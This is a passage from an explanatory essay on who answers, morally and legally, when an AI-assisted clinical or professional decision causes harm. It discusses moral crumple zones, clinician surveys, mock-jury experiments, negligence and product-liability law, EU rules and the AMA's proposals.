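| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to the people affected | The radiologist can't tell the patient why the tool marked the image as normal |
| Public accountability | A way for citizens to get an explanation from a public body | A public hospital can't explain the error because the developer keeps its tests confidential |
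| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and can do it | Nobody at the hospital thought it was their job to check the update |

Blaming the radiologist, fairly or not, would fill only the first gap. The patient still wouldn't know why the tool missed the cancer, and the hospital might again install an update without checking it.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed for a system's errors. Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, drew attention to how readily people blame whoever was nearest to the error. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology and its makers rather than the people inside. The two worries are compatible, because people may blame someone even when nobody deserves it.

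Smith and colleagues think that developers already use clinicians in this way. Companies describe their tools as merely informing decisions, so the clinician appears wholly responsible for following bad advice or rejecting good advice. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument and compares the clinician to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. In many collisions, the software gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over safely.

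The radiologist who missed the cancer is only partly in this position. They had no control over the update or the reading time, but they could have acted on the shadow. If the shadow had been too faint for anyone to see, blaming the radiologist would clearly be a case of a moral crumple zone. Applying the term to every professional who is blamed would excuse people who ignored evidence they could see.

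Misplaced blame can also harm the clinician. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians often feel responsible for an error even when their organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the error can help them cope. Lawton and colleagues expect that learning to be harder when nobody can explain what the AI did, and predict that many clinicians will learn not to use it.

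### Who should answer for the error

Smith and colleagues reject holding the professional alone responsible, but they first set out a good case for it. Doctors already take advice from colleagues and computers, and their job is to weigh it and notice mistakes. Professional regulators can stop a dangerous doctor from practising, but have no such power over a software company. Patients also know whom to ask if they know that the doctor is responsible.

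Smith and colleagues object that a doctor can question a colleague's reasoning but not an opaque tool's. The developer sells the tool because it can find things that doctors can't, yet expects doctors to notice when it is wrong. Doctors may not be free to avoid the tool if official guidance recommends it, the hospital has paid for it and their insurer expects them to use it. If doctors must take all the blame, they would be justified in refusing to use AI, and patients would lose whatever benefit it offers.

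This objection is strongest when the doctor cannot check the advice. Smith and colleagues accept that it would be weaker if tools could provide adequate explanations, though they doubt that complex tools ever will. The radiologist in the missed cancer case didn't need an explanation from the tool to follow up a shadow they had already seen.

Smith and colleagues argue that professionals and developers should share moral responsibility. On their account, people are responsible for a harm if they acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. Developers meet both conditions because they choose to sell clinical tools and know that doctors will sometimes accept a wrong result.

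Their example is a system, never used on patients, that learned to predict deaths from pneumonia. In its training data, patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. The system therefore counted asthma as a sign of lower risk. A doctor who trusted it during a busy winter might have sent such a patient home. The doctor should have caught the error, but the developer should have foreseen that a busy doctor might miss it. A warning to double-check the output would remove only part of the developer's responsibility, because the developer knows that people don't always manage to.

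The engineer whose work led to a faulty output may be impossible to identify. Smith and colleagues suggest treating the company as a single responsible party. They also want clinicians who had no part in developing a tool to be able to examine it critically.

The case for holding the institution responsible is that it controls the conditions in which professionals work. In the missed cancer case, the hospital chose the tool, installed the update and set the reading time. It can change all three, while the radiologist can only try harder next time. Lawton and colleagues suggest that looking for negligence in the system, instead of starting with an individual's fault, might be better for both patients and clinicians. But a hospital may come to treat compensation as a routine expense, and its staff may take less care if they are never held accountable. The hospital also can't repair the developer's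 model.

These positions are easier to combine if the duty to explain doesn't depend on who is to blame. The hospital could be required to give every patient the first explanation and collect the information it needs from the radiologist and the developer. Each would still be responsible for the part they controlled.

Lawton and colleagues also propose changing the tools to give clinicians more control over the decisions they answer for. For example, a diabetes tool could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient could then discuss the options. Smith and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because a doctor can't check an opaque prediction either. But predictions leave more to the doctor and patient, such as judging how much the patient would mind daily injections.

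### What clinicians say

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 staff at a National Health Service trust in the West Midlands of England. Most were clinicians, and the rest were AI developers and administrators. Twenty-eight (70%) believed clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) believed developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 people must have held both views. Many clinicians may therefore accept responsibility for their decisions but not think they should bear it alone.

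One doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong advice would fall on the developers. Another worried that if an X-ray tool led to unnecessary invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system." Developers were also unsure, and one asked whether putting a patient in the wrong place in the queue would be "a user error or an algorithmic fault."

The trust had some of the information needed to answer such questions. An administrator said that staff logged every AI recommendation and whether anyone followed it. The administrator also said that when errors recurred, staff investigated both the software and its users. But clinicians worried that the AI logs weren't part of the trust's process for investigating serious incidents.

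The percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. The researchers counted themes in open conversations, so someone who never mentioned developers might still want them to share responsibility. Another 18 people declined to take part, and junior staff may have hesitated to disagree with senior colleagues in the focus groups.

Research papers on people working with AI also tend to leave responsibility with the clinician. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, of which 27 discussed accountability and 13 took that position. Some justified it by the limited reliability of current AI. Two noted that developers, vendors and the people who design workflows increasingly influence decisions for which clinicians remain responsible. Strong and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and control. They also found that studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested arrangements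 for it.

### Whether stating responsibility improves diagnoses

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors' diagnostic accuracy depends on what a system tells them about responsibility. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed data from the 96 who passed attention checks.

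Each physician read ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from the language model GPT-5.2. They could change their answer only if the two diagnoses differed. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups, and the final analysis included 24 from each group.

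| Group | What the system told physicians | Final accuracy | Difference between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | They alone were responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | They and the AI were equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Disagreement prompts | When they disagreed with the AI, to check the information and take responsibility for the decision | 71.7% | 0.040 |

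The group with disagreement prompts was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group, or about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases. The true benefit could be much smaller or larger (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7 points). Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made almost no difference. The equal-responsibility group was 9.6 points less accurate than the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07).

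The most successful arrangement, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", changed when the reminder appeared and what the physician was asked to do, but took no responsibility away from the physician. The equal group shared responsibility with the AI system, according to Liu and Wu's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry. Software can't be held accountable to a patient as a company can, so the experiment doesn't test Smith and colleagues' proposal.

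The confidence results add less than they seem to. Liu and Wu probably compared each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. If they had calculated the difference separately for each case, the figure of 0.040 would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in the wrong diagnoses they submitted. Using averages, and assuming that most physicians were overconfident, average confidence was about 74% in the control group and 76% in the group with disagreement prompts, so the difference shrank mainly because accuracy rose. In the equal-responsibility group, average confidence would have been about 88%, although only half of the diagnoses were right.

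### Better checking or more switching

The prompts might have led physicians to check their diagnoses more carefully, or just to switch to the AI's answer more often. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and disagreement-prompt groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. Although these rates did not differ significantly between the equal-responsibility and disagreement-prompt groups, one got 72% of final diagnoses right and the other 50%. Initial accuracy did not differ significantly across the four groups.

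More switching therefore can't explain the improvement by itself. What matters is which answers physicians change:

Final accuracy = initial accuracy + errors corrected − right answers spoiled

In an invented example, two groups each start with 55 right answers out of 100 and change 25 answers. The first group corrects 20 errors and spoils 3 right answers, finishing with 72 right. The second corrects 7 and spoils 12, finishing with 50. The remaining changes replace one wrong answer with another. Similar amounts of switching could therefore produce results like Liu and Wu's.

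This explanation holds only if GPT-5.2 was wrong in some of the cases. If it had been right in all of them, every switch to its answer would have corrected an error, and the equal-responsibility group should have done better than the control group. Liu and Wu don't report the model's own accuracy, or how often physicians adopted its right and wrong answers. Chance may also have lowered the equal-responsibility group's score.

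Physicians in the disagreement-prompt group may have chosen better because they checked the case again, as the prompt asked. But according to the registry entry, they also saw the AI's confidence level, which the other physicians did not, although the paper states that the groups differed only in how the system allocated responsibility. A physician could have switched when the AI was confident and kept their own answer when it wasn't, without checking anything. To separate these explanations, researchers would need one group that sees only the AI's confidence and another that sees only the prompt. They should also deliberately include wrong advice and record how long physicians spend on each disagreement.

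The study has other limits. With 24 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad diagnosticians could noticeably change a group's average. The physicians knew what their group's responsibility statement said, and no patient could be harmed by a mistake. A sentence on a screen is much weaker than the threat of a complaint or a lawsuit, so the result for full responsibility doesn't show that real accountability has no effect.

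Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally may have led physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI, though they acknowledge that they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Physicians in both the equal-responsibility and disagreement-prompt groups reported less mental effort and better collaboration with the AI. Hospital staff might therefore give equally good reviews to an arrangement that helped and one that didn't.

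The prompts are still worth testing in practice, because they take little effort and appear only when there is a disagreement. They might have helped in the missed cancer case, but only if the radiologist had recorded the shadow before seeing the tool's result. They wouldn't help when the professional and the AI make the same mistake. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the prompts after seeing them many times.

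### How clients and patients assign blame

Professionals may also change how they work because of how they expect others to judge them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play a student choosing courses with an academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

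Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use them again, even though the mistake had done no harm. They did not trust the AI assistant more for catching it. There was no significant difference between advisers who asked for the AI's help and those who received an automatic warning, although trust in the adviser tended to fall least with automatic warnings.

Kim and colleagues conclude that people still held the adviser responsible, but the researchers inferred this from trust and didn't ask about responsibility. A student might think an adviser less competent without blaming them for anything. The AI was also right every time it intervened, so the study can't show whom people would blame if the AI had missed the mistake or caused one.

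In a medical follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two mistakes or none, and every scan eventually succeeded. In the combined data from both studies, mistakes lowered all eight measures of how participants saw the human expert but didn't significantly affect trust in the AI.

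How the AI was used mattered more in the medical study. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked it for help, and 4.6 when the technician had no AI and consulted a reference book, which may have looked like inexperience. The difference between asking the AI and consulting the book was small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that patients think less of a professional who asks AI for help. But professionals who care about their reputation may prefer automatic checks, whether or not those checks catch more errors.

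In both experiments, somebody corrected the mistake in time. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, examines cases in which patients were injured. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that people held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

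A second study by the same team compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. In the first, the AI did the main task with limited oversight. In the second, it produced a result for the doctor to review. In the third, it contributed to an assessment that the doctor also made independently. Participants held the hospital less responsible in the third case and were less likely to complain. This fits the mock jurors' judgements in the CT experiment.

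People may also blame the software. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, surveyed 1,653 people in Germany about diagnoses that a physician made with support from either an AI system or a human colleague. Respondents tended to hold the AI system morally responsible. Software can't apologise to the patient or pay for their care, although blaming it is understandable when it gives bad advice.

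Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is good advice if doctors form their own view of each case. But a hospital could also give a doctor a visible role and only 90 seconds to perform it, and patients would struggle to tell the difference. The hospital might then be blamed less without making anyone safer, and the doctor could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had little control over.

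## Legal liability when an AI-assisted decision causes harm

A patient who blames a doctor, a hospital or a piece of software needs a legal claim before anyone has to pay compensation. In the CT case, a radiologist dismissed a correct AI flag and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer, but would have to prove something different against each.

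| Route | Who pays | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The radiologist, usually through an insurer | The reading fell below the standard of a competent radiologist, and a competent one would probably have prevented the damage |
| Employer's liability for staff | The hospital | The same, and that the radiologist was an employee doing their job |
| The hospital's own negligence | The hospital | The hospital chose, tested, configured or staffed the tool carelessly, and this caused the damage |
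| Product liability | The developer | The tool was defective, and the defect caused the damage |
| Contract | The hospital or the developer, depending on the terms | Usually nothing, because the patient is not a party and has no claim under it |

The details vary between countries and between US states.

### The radiologist's negligence

Under English law, as Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), a doctor is liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, not simply for making the wrong one. Missing a bleed is therefore not automatically negligent. Courts still use a test from *Bolam*, a 1957 case about a patient severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctors had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints, but they won because responsible medical opinion at the time accepted more than one practice. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997,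 made clear that such an opinion must also have a logical basis. US courts likewise compare a doctor with competent colleagues, usually relying on expert witnesses.

In the CT case, the radiologist's experts would testify that competent colleagues could have missed this bleed. The patient's experts would say that any competent radiologist would have seen it, or would at least have asked for a second opinion after the flag. The patient could also rely on *Bolitho*. If a second opinion takes minutes and a missed bleed can kill, dismissing flags without one may be hard to defend logically, even if many radiologists do it. Berz cites a 1999 case in which a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient.

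The patient must also prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the careless reading more likely than not caused the damage. If prompt treatment prevents the damage in 40% of similar patients, a traditional negligence claim would fail however careless the reading was, because this patient would probably have suffered the damage anyway. Some US states allow compensation for the lost chance of recovery.

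Patients often struggle to prove any of this because the hospital has most of the information. Berz writes that English courts used to shift the burden of proof to defendants in some cases but have since cut back on this. They now rely more on clinical guidelines. Following a guideline is good evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departed from one without explanation may lose the case.

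AI could also change what counts as reasonable care. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says the standard of care may come to include it. In 2019 Froomkin and colleagues argued that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Berz argues that accuracy alone should not create such a duty, partly because better average results can hide systematic harm to minority groups. In Berz's view, doctors have a duty to use or rely on a tool only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information about its general performance and its individual outputs.

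Endorsement is a sensible condition, since a radiologist can't validate software on their own. The requirement to explain individual outputs is harder to defend. If a tool found far more bleeds than radiologists but nobody could explain its flags, a patient whose radiologist ignored a flag would have a weaker claim, even though following it might have saved them. Duke's nurses used an unexplained risk score sensibly because they knew how it behaved and checked the patient's chart.

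### The hospital's liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for its employees' negligence. This helps patients because a hospital can generally pay more than a single doctor can. But many US radiologists work for separate practices, so the hospital may argue that the radiologist was not its employee.

Vicarious liability doesn't extend to the software's mistakes. Berz points out that AI systems are proprietary tools that outside companies design and control, not employees. If the tool had missed the bleed and the radiologist had reasonably missed it too, no employee would have been negligent, and the patient would need another legal basis for a claim.

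The patient could instead argue that the hospital was negligent. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, suggested in Payne's *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024) that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly. In the CT case, the patient might point to a lack of local validation, a threshold that produced constant false alarms, or a workload that left only seconds for each scan. The patient would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have acted differently, and that someone would then probably have found the bleed in time.

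Hospital records can help one defendant and hurt another. In the invented error review of this case, a log showed that 95 of the last 100 flags from the same scanner were false. The radiologist could use the log to explain the override, and the patient could use it to argue that the hospital should have fixed the threshold. A hospital might therefore be tempted not to keep one. Berz argues that existing case law reduces this temptation, because courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls.

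### The developer's liability for its product

US product liability law generally recognises three kinds of defect: manufacturing mistakes, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. In the CT case, the tool found the bleed, so the patient couldn't argue that it had missed it. They could argue that the display made the flag too easy to dismiss, or that the developer hadn't warned hospitals about false alarms. They would probably need to show that a safer design was practical and would have changed the radiologist's decision. A test in which other radiologists read the same scan with two displays could provide that evidence.

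If the tool had marked the scan as normal and the radiologist had agreed, the claim against the developer would be stronger. One missed bleed still wouldn't prove a defect, because no tool finds every bleed. The patient might need to show that the tool missed more bleeds than the developer had claimed, or that an untested update had made it worse. The developer has most of that evidence, and would argue that the radiologist should have caught the error.

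NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists other factors that affect a patient's chance of compensation, such as how many parties contributed to the harm and whether federal law blocks the claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process. Most AI devices reached the market by easier routes, so that decision usually gives their developers less protection.

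Few published court decisions deal directly with AI-assisted care. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract between two businesses therefore helped determine whom the patient's family could hold liable.

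This decision doesn't bind courts in other states. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. His claim seems to be about AI in general, and the Alabama case shows that a developer of medical software can still avoid liability by leaving the decision to a doctor. No court appears to have ruled on a radiologist who overrode a correct AI flag, but such disputes may have occurred, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and leave no public record.

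### Contracts between hospitals and developers

A contract can shift the cost to another party after a court decides who owes the patient money. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a *liability cap* limits what a party has to pay.

Suppose the tool misses a bleed and a court orders the hospital to pay the patient $4 million. The developer has promised to indemnify the hospital for errors in the tool's output, but only up to one year's fees, which are $200,000. The hospital gets $200,000 back and pays the other $3.8 million itself.

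Other contracts make the hospital indemnify the developer. If a court ordered the hospital to pay $3 million and the developer $1 million, the hospital would have to reimburse the developer, bringing its own total to $4 million. The patient receives the same amount in each case if whoever owes it can pay, but the developer has less financial reason to prevent future errors.

A lawyer quoted by Healio (2024) advised medical practices to "push back hard" and require AI companies to indemnify them for errors. NSO also recommends negotiating for the developer to carry adequate insurance, since an indemnity from a start-up with no money is worth little. It further recommends getting the developer to agree that disclaimers in the terms of service won't apply. NSO calls it a buyer's market, which may be true for a large hospital choosing between ten image-reading tools, but less so for a small hospital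 that depends on its records supplier.

Individual doctors often accept terms without negotiating. A clinician writing for KevinMD (2026) describes clicking "I agree" on a software update and later realising what such agreements contained. The writer quotes typical disclaimers, such as "Not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent any disease," and concludes that the clinician is liable. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the patient never agreed to the terms and a court may give a disclaimer little weight if the company advertised the tool for the use it disclaimed. But the Alabama case suggests that the clinician's worry is reasonable.

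### European product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it harder for developers to rely on such terms. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so for some years two hospitals using similar tools could be subject to different rules.

The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

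Several provisions would help a patient whose bleed the tool had missed:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.
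- A mistake by someone else, such as the radiologist, doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient.
- The developer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient.

The developer can rebut these presumptions. In most member states it can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Patients can't rely on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules until those rules apply to medical devices in August 2028. In the original CT case, where the tool correctly flagged the bleed, the patient would still have trouble showing that the tool was defective.

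The directive covers defective products but not careless doctors or hospitals. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The withdrawal matters less for decision support than it may seem, because the proposal excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision. The rationale was that these cases were no harder to prove than ordinary claims. Berz objects that doctors can't easily question advice based on hidden biases or misleading correlations. If Berz is right, the proposal would have excluded the patients who most needed help proving their claims.

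### Liability for rejecting good advice and following bad advice

A professional can face a negligence claim after wrongly rejecting an AI tool's output or after wrongly accepting it. For example, a tool might flag a brain bleed in two patients with stroke symptoms. The radiologist rejects the first flag, which is correct, and the bleed goes untreated. The radiologist then accepts the second flag, but that patient has no bleed. The second patient's doctors withhold a clot-dissolving drug because it would be dangerous if there were bleeding, and a treatable clot leaves the patient disabled.

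A radiologist is not negligent merely for following or rejecting an AI tool's advice. The court would ask what a competent radiologist would have done with the same scan and the same information about the tool. But the court already knows whether the tool was right, which the radiologist did not know when making the decision.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge such mistakes in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. They gave 652 participants the brain-bleed case and 682 participants a case about a missed lung cancer. In every version, the radiologist missed the abnormality, and participants decided whether to side with the plaintiff. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often it made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*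 gives rounded results for several versions of the bleed case.

| What mock jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| AI had found it | 72.9% |
| No AI | About 56% |
| AI had missed it too | 50.0% |
| AI had missed it too, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |

For the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found it and 65.2% when the AI had missed it. If the five groups were of equal size, the true difference could be from about 11 to 34 percentage points for the bleed and from 3 to 24 for the cancer. There is therefore good evidence that a correct flag hurts the radiologist's defence, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that an AI making the same mistake helps the defence is weaker, because the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

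Agreeing with the tool is also not a safe legal strategy. Half of the jurors in the study still sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake.

The false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that contain a bleed, made a large difference. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes. But the jurors in the last row were judging a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. They may have decided it was reasonable to rely on a tool whose all-clear was rarely wrong. If so, a hospital whose tool often misses bleeds shouldn't expect the same sympathy.

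### How the reading order affects blame

The same team's follow-up CT experiment was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice.

The first figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier study, which makes both figures more believable. The second is close to the 56% for the version without AI. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the extra blame that follows a correct flag, although participants in the two studies answered different questions.

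A second reading takes time, and the first opinion must be recorded to help in court. Radiologists may find it easier to order another test whenever the AI flags something. Suppose 30 of 100 flags are correct. A radiologist who orders follow-up tests for all 100 patients never has to defend an override, but 70 of them have tests they didn't need. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned in Penn State's account that patients would bear the anxiety and discomfort of such tests and everyone would bear the cost.

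### What mock juries can't show

The participants judged a short written case, whereas real jurors see the scan, hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the evidence. Any of these could lead them to give the AI's result more or less weight. The radiologist's lawyer might explain the false alarms, and the patient's lawyer might ask about each ignored alert in turn. Cohen told Payne that testimony about ignoring multiple alerts is "exactly the kind of evidence" a physician's lawyer wouldn't want a jury to hear.

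A finding of breach of duty by mock jurors wouldn't settle the case, because the patient would still have to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented the brain damage. These studies also don't show how much money jurors would award, or how they would divide payment between the radiologist, hospital and developer. They didn't test cases in which a false alarm harmed the patient.

The results may still affect real cases that never reach a jury. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the team, told Penn State that such information can help people decide whether to settle. If insurers expect jurors to punish an override, they may offer more to settle, even if a real jury would have been more lenient.

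### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework for clinical AI on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, 2026). The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). In its view, the party best placed to understand a risk and prevent harm should generally be accountable.

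That principle works well when the developer, the hospital and the radiologist each controlled a different cause of the error. It would be harder to apply when several parties could have prevented the same cause. The framework's focus on indemnities also makes sense, because a developer that passes its liability to the hospital has less reason to use its control over the software to prevent harm.

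Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

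The case for protecting physicians from liability is strongest when they can't check the tool's inputs. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Blaming a doctor who couldn't have known about the faulty inputs would make the doctor a moral crumple zone.

The scope of the protection depends on what "as intended" means. Almost every developer says that a doctor should check the output. If a law treated a failure to notice an error as a failure to check, the protection would rarely apply. If it protected every doctor who followed the on-screen instructions, it might protect even careless ones. It is also unclear whether the protection would cover the radiologist in the CT case, who caused harm by overriding a correct AI output. If it didn't, doctors might have even more reason to follow the tool,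 since the law would protect them when they followed bad advice but not when they rejected good advice.

A patient could also end up with nobody to sue if a state protected the physician and its courts followed Alabama in letting the developer rely on its licence. Requiring the developer to have insurance wouldn't help, because liability insurance pays only if the developer is liable. A law that protects physicians should therefore also make someone else liable to the patient, which seems to be the aim of the AMA's policy.

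### Objections and interests

The AMA represents physicians, who would face fewer claims and perhaps pay lower insurance premiums under its proposals. The other parties also stand to gain from their positions.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards approved guidance that holds doctors responsible for their decisions even if an employer supplied the AI. Payne reports that doctors must be able to explain their reasons whether they follow the tool or reject it, and that failing to apply human judgement to its output violates their professional duties. Holding doctors responsible gives patients one person who has to answer for the decision, and gives doctors a reason to think before accepting the tool's advice.

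Boards can discipline only doctors, so they naturally concentrate on them. The guidance is voluntary for the boards and concerns professional duties rather than compensation. But Kristi Kung, a healthcare lawyer, told Payne that the same standards of care matter in malpractice cases. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected that the guidance made physicians solely liable and said liability should be shared.

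Ehrenfeld made a similar complaint about a federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. That complaint seems exaggerated. According to the AMA's own summary, the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm, so a doctor who had made them would have a defence.

Developers can argue that they never see the patient and don't control the hospital's threshold, staffing or records. If they had to pay for every error that a doctor should have caught, they might charge more or stop selling useful tools. They also profit when customers bear the cost of errors. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that are out of proportion to a product's risk. Its request concerns regulation rather than who should compensate patients,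 but less monitoring could also leave injured patients with less evidence.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. That reasoning is sound for flaws inside the model, but hospitals would also save money under this arrangement, and the developer can't see whether a hospital has too few nurses to answer the alerts. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that in most US states, healthcare providers are liable when something goes wrong with a patient, whether or not AI was involved.

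Patients' lawyers have good reason to oppose shielding doctors from liability. A malpractice claim has a familiar, insured defendant, while a claim against a developer may need expensive experts on software as well as medicine. If experts would cost $150,000 and the likely award is $200,000, few lawyers would take the case, however badly the doctor or developer had behaved. American plaintiffs' lawyers usually earn a share of the award, so they also gain from having more defendants who can pay.

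Scholars have less money at stake, and many favour dividing liability. Hilbert told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible." Cohen was surprised that the medical boards put so much emphasis on physicians, but acknowledged obstacles to suing developers. Berz keeps the clinician legally accountable for the decision but moves some of the burden of justifying a tool to the people who design and approve it. Courts could divide liability under existing negligence law, but each patient would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out how a particular court would do so.

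Some companies may accept liability without waiting for the courts. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic, the company testing automated prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. Anderson sees this as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept a share of liability. However, a company that only advises doctors has less reason to do so than Doctronic, because it can still say that the doctor made the decision, while there may be no doctor to blame for a renewal by Doctronic.

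## How lawyers, child-protection workers and judges answer for AI-assisted decisions

When a radiologist misses a bleed, a later scan will probably show it. The radiologist could lose their licence, and an insurer may pay the patient. Some lessons about AI decision support in hospitals may depend on these conditions. Lawyers work under similar conditions, but child-protection workers and judges often don't, so comparing the three professions helps to show which lessons apply outside hospitals.

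| | Lawyer filing a brief | Agency deciding whether to investigate a family | Judge deciding on bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The lawyer named on the filing | A supervisor, after a call screener's recommendation | The judge |
| Who can check the output | Anyone with access to a legal database | Staff who have the caller's account and the county's records | The judge and both sides' lawyers, if they know which facts went into the score |
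| Who can contest the decision | The opposing lawyers and the court | The family, but usually only after an investigation has begun | The defendant, through a lawyer |
| How soon an error shows | Often within weeks | After months or years, if ever | Within months if a released defendant is arrested, but never if the judge detained someone needlessly |

### The lawyer's signature

Many lawyers use language models for research and drafting, and the models can invent a court case complete with a judge, a date and a quotation. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every brief. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a brief certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This applies even if another person or a language model wrote the arguments. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a court that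 punishes a lawyer under this rule must also hold the lawyer's firm responsible.

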